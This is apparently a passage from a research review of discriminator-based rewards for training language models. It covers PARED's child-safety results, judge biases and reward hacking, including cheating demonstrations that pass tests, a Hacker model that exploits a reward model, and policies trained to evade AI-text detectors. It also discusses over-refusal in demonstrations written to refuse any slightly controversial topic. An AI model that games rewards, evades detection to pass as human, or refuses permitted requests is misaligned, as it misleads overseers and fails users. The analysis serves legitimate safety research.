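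SPIN's answer about the economy of Horsham is a reason for caution. The model had learned to begin with a disclaimer, as an honest answer would, but it went on to give forecasts that were probably invented.

PARED's evidence on harmlessness is also indirect. The discriminator's inputs include a harmlessness score from Gemma 3 27B, so a rise in that score after training would partly show that the policy had learned to write responses Gemma scores highly. The independent measure is the judgment of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Wiliński and colleagues instructed to consider safety, suitability for the audience, helpfulness and clarity. Half of the test prompts came from a collection meant to test harmlessness, but the published win rates combine the results on those prompts with the results on the rest.

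| Audience | SFT | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Children | 85.8% | 91.5% |

For the child audience, the judge had instructions to prefer safer and more conservative answers. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations under similar instructions to refuse when in doubt and send the child to a trusted adult. The high win rate therefore shows that the policy adopted this approach, but not that the approach serves children well, since a model that refuses too much also fails to do what people want.

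In one test conversation, a child asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal as one. The original model says that using animals as weapons is wrong, but then returns to the pipe and suggests using it as a baton, a spear or a club. The SFT model refuses and recommends talking to a trusted adult. After PARED, the model refuses in the same words and also suggests alternatives, such as physical activity or writing about the problem. In this example, SFT had already removed the harmful content, and PARED made the refusal more useful.

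The papers on SPIN, GAD, RARO, PARED and VARL report no tests of whether the trained models tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), resist jailbreaks, or admit to not knowing something. The closest result to a standard safety test is discouraging, and it concerns a reward model rather than a policy. When Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraChat's targets, its accuracy on safety questions fell to chance.

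### What model judges prefer

Most of the remaining evidence is win rates, which are only as reliable as the judge. The style, length or even order of the responses may bias a model judge's verdicts.

In the story experiment, Damani and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5, the final judge, not to reward length, ornate vocabulary or heavy description. The model trained on Gemini's verdict alone often produced overwritten stories, yet it still had a slightly higher win rate than VARL. This suggests that telling a judge to ignore a style does not always stop it from rewarding that style.

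The order of the two responses can also decide the result. When Wiliński and colleagues compared the original Gemma model with a version trained with DPO, Gemini's verdict changed with the order in 507 of 800 pairs. Such pairs count as ties and are left out of the win rate, but this does not explain PARED's lead over SFT. If each tie counts as half a win, PARED scores 81% and SFT 74%, which is about the same gap.

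The very long responses that PARED's frozen discriminator encouraged did worse than those from SFT, so length bias doesn't explain the whole gain. The judge may still have preferred somewhat longer or more polished responses, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that style or length may account for part of the gain.

### Norms that are hard to write down

The main argument for discriminator rewards is that human-written examples reflect norms that nobody has stated. For example, a programmer who fixes a colleague's code usually changes little of it, but few people would think to include that in a reward function. A reward model trained on preferences can also learn such norms, but only if people compare responses that differ in whether they follow them.

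PARED gives an example of a norm that is easy to get wrong when writing a reward by hand. It scores helpfulness without regard to safety, so a refusal gets 1 or 2 out of 10 even when the request is harmful. The same refusal gets 9 or 10 for harmlessness, which is scored without regard to usefulness. Full compliance with a harmful request gets roughly the reverse, so a reward that averages the two scores rates it about the same as a proper refusal. The discriminator can learn the difference from the demonstrations because the two responses have different features even when their averages are equal.

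This may partly explain why reinforcement learning on the simple average lowered Qwen's win rate after SFT, while PARED raised it. The explanation is incomplete, because the simple average did much better than PARED with Gemma as the policy.

The other argument is that a refitted discriminator reacts to whatever the policy starts to overdo, while a penalty written in advance covers only the tricks someone foresaw. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies this idea to a model that generates chords. The model gets a task reward and a discriminator reward of $-\log(1-D)$, so unrealistic chords that score well on the task lose some of their reward. The discriminator trains only when the policy has begun to fool it, which is when the recent average discriminator reward is above 1 (a $D$ of about 0.63).

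### Recognising the writer instead of the quality

The most basic objection is that the discriminator learns who wrote a response, not whether it is good. Wiliński and colleagues' classifiers distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers with an AUC of 0.875. The AUC was only 0.676 in a control where GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, but only one set under the instructions for good demonstrations. Much of what the classifiers detected in the main comparison was apparently the difference between the two models, even though they saw only eight features and none of the wording.

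A policy whose answers were indistinguishable from those of careful experts in every respect would be equally careful. But real training stops well before that point, and the policy learns to remove the easily detected differences first, so it can resemble the experts without being as careful. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their simulated users that matching content and seeming human are separate.

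Developers have several ways to respond:

- A feature map can hide signs of origin, such as formatting, and keep the properties that matter. It helps only with qualities that someone has thought to include.
- A verifier can judge correctness, so that the discriminator affects only the manner of a correct answer. This is VARL's approach, and it requires a task with a usable check.
- The positive and negative examples can come from nearly the same source. Sun and van der Schaar did this by comparing a model before and after SFT.

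A developer can also train the classifier directly on quality. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, one language model, the Hacker, searches for responses that get undeservedly high scores from a fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor learns to distinguish these from good responses using the reward model's internal activations, and its output limits the reward during training. This addresses the objection but loses the main convenience of a discriminator, that its labels require no judgment of quality.

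### Copied mistakes and other people's values

People guess, flatter each other, repeat falsehoods and hold prejudices. A policy that matched human writing perfectly would show these faults as often as the writers do. The calculation for Countdown-Code suggests that a policy could show a fault more often than the writers do if the verifier accepts the fault and the fault is easier to produce than good work.

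The obvious reply is to choose the targets carefully, as Damani and colleagues did by keeping only stories that Reddit users had rated highly. However, the filter has to use a different check from the one that the policy will later try to satisfy. Khalifa and colleagues followed common practice and kept only demonstrations that passed the returned test. This could not remove the cheating demonstrations, because the cheating was meant to pass that test.

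Whoever selects the targets also decides which values the policy learns. PARED instructed GPT-5.1 to refuse any even slightly controversial topic in its child demonstrations and to help with bypassing parental controls in its adult ones. A parent might disagree with both instructions. The discriminator would pass these choices on to the policy just as faithfully as better ones, and because they are spread over thousands of examples, they are harder to inspect than a written rule. PARED's small set of named features makes inspection easier, since a developer can at least see which properties increase the reward.

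### The ceiling set by the targets

Perfect imitation makes a policy as good as the writers of its targets and no better. A refitted discriminator actively enforces this limit. Suppose that 5% of the target answers are excellent, while the policy has somehow learned to write excellent answers half the time. An optimal discriminator that notices the difference gives an excellent answer

$$D^* = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.5} \approx 0.09,$$

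and an ordinary one about 0.66. Training then makes the policy worse. For the discriminator, unusual excellence is as suspicious as an unusual number of ominous stories.

With a verifier, a model can surpass the target writers on whatever the verifier measures. In VARL, the discriminator trains only on responses that pass, so its reward doesn't penalize the model for passing more often than those writers do. Qualities that only the discriminator measures, such as style, are still limited to the writers' level. Damani and colleagues suggest that combining a verifier with a discriminator can produce human-like policies with superhuman performance in some cases. Their experiments with human-written targets do not show this, because the model still failed to fix 35% of the programs and lost most of its comparisons with Reddit's writers.

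Using better target answers also raises the limit on how good the policy can become. A developer could train only on the best 5% of answers, which set a standard that most writers rarely reach, but a large discriminator can memorise the smaller dataset more easily. Most current uses are also far from the limit. A small model that wrote bug fixes as reliably as a good programmer would already be a great improvement, and a developer could stop using the discriminator once the policy matched the target answers in quality.

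### Text that passes for a person's

A discriminator trained on human writing detects machine-written text, and the policy is trained to evade it. Success therefore makes it harder for people who need to know whether a person wrote something to find out. Wang and colleagues warn that a model which can pass for a particular person is well suited to impersonation, fraud and manipulation. Their model can imitate a new person without further training. They used public data or data that people had agreed to share, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors as safeguards.

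A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. A developer can add it when the model generates text, after training, so training against the discriminator doesn't remove it. But this works only if whoever runs the model wants to add it. Ordinary detectors are less promising, because a developer can use any available detector as another discriminator.

Human targets can also teach a model to be dishonest about itself. A person answering a question about tablecloths might mention their grandmother's method, and a model that imitates this falsely claims to have a grandmother. For their experiment on choosing among drafts, Wiliński and colleagues instructed the model never to answer as if it had personal memories, feelings or relationships. With human-written targets, a discriminator would reward the model for breaking such an instruction, since a lack of personal stories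 would distinguish its responses from human ones. Removing the stories from the targets, or using a feature map that ignores them, would avoid this conflict while keeping the practical advice.
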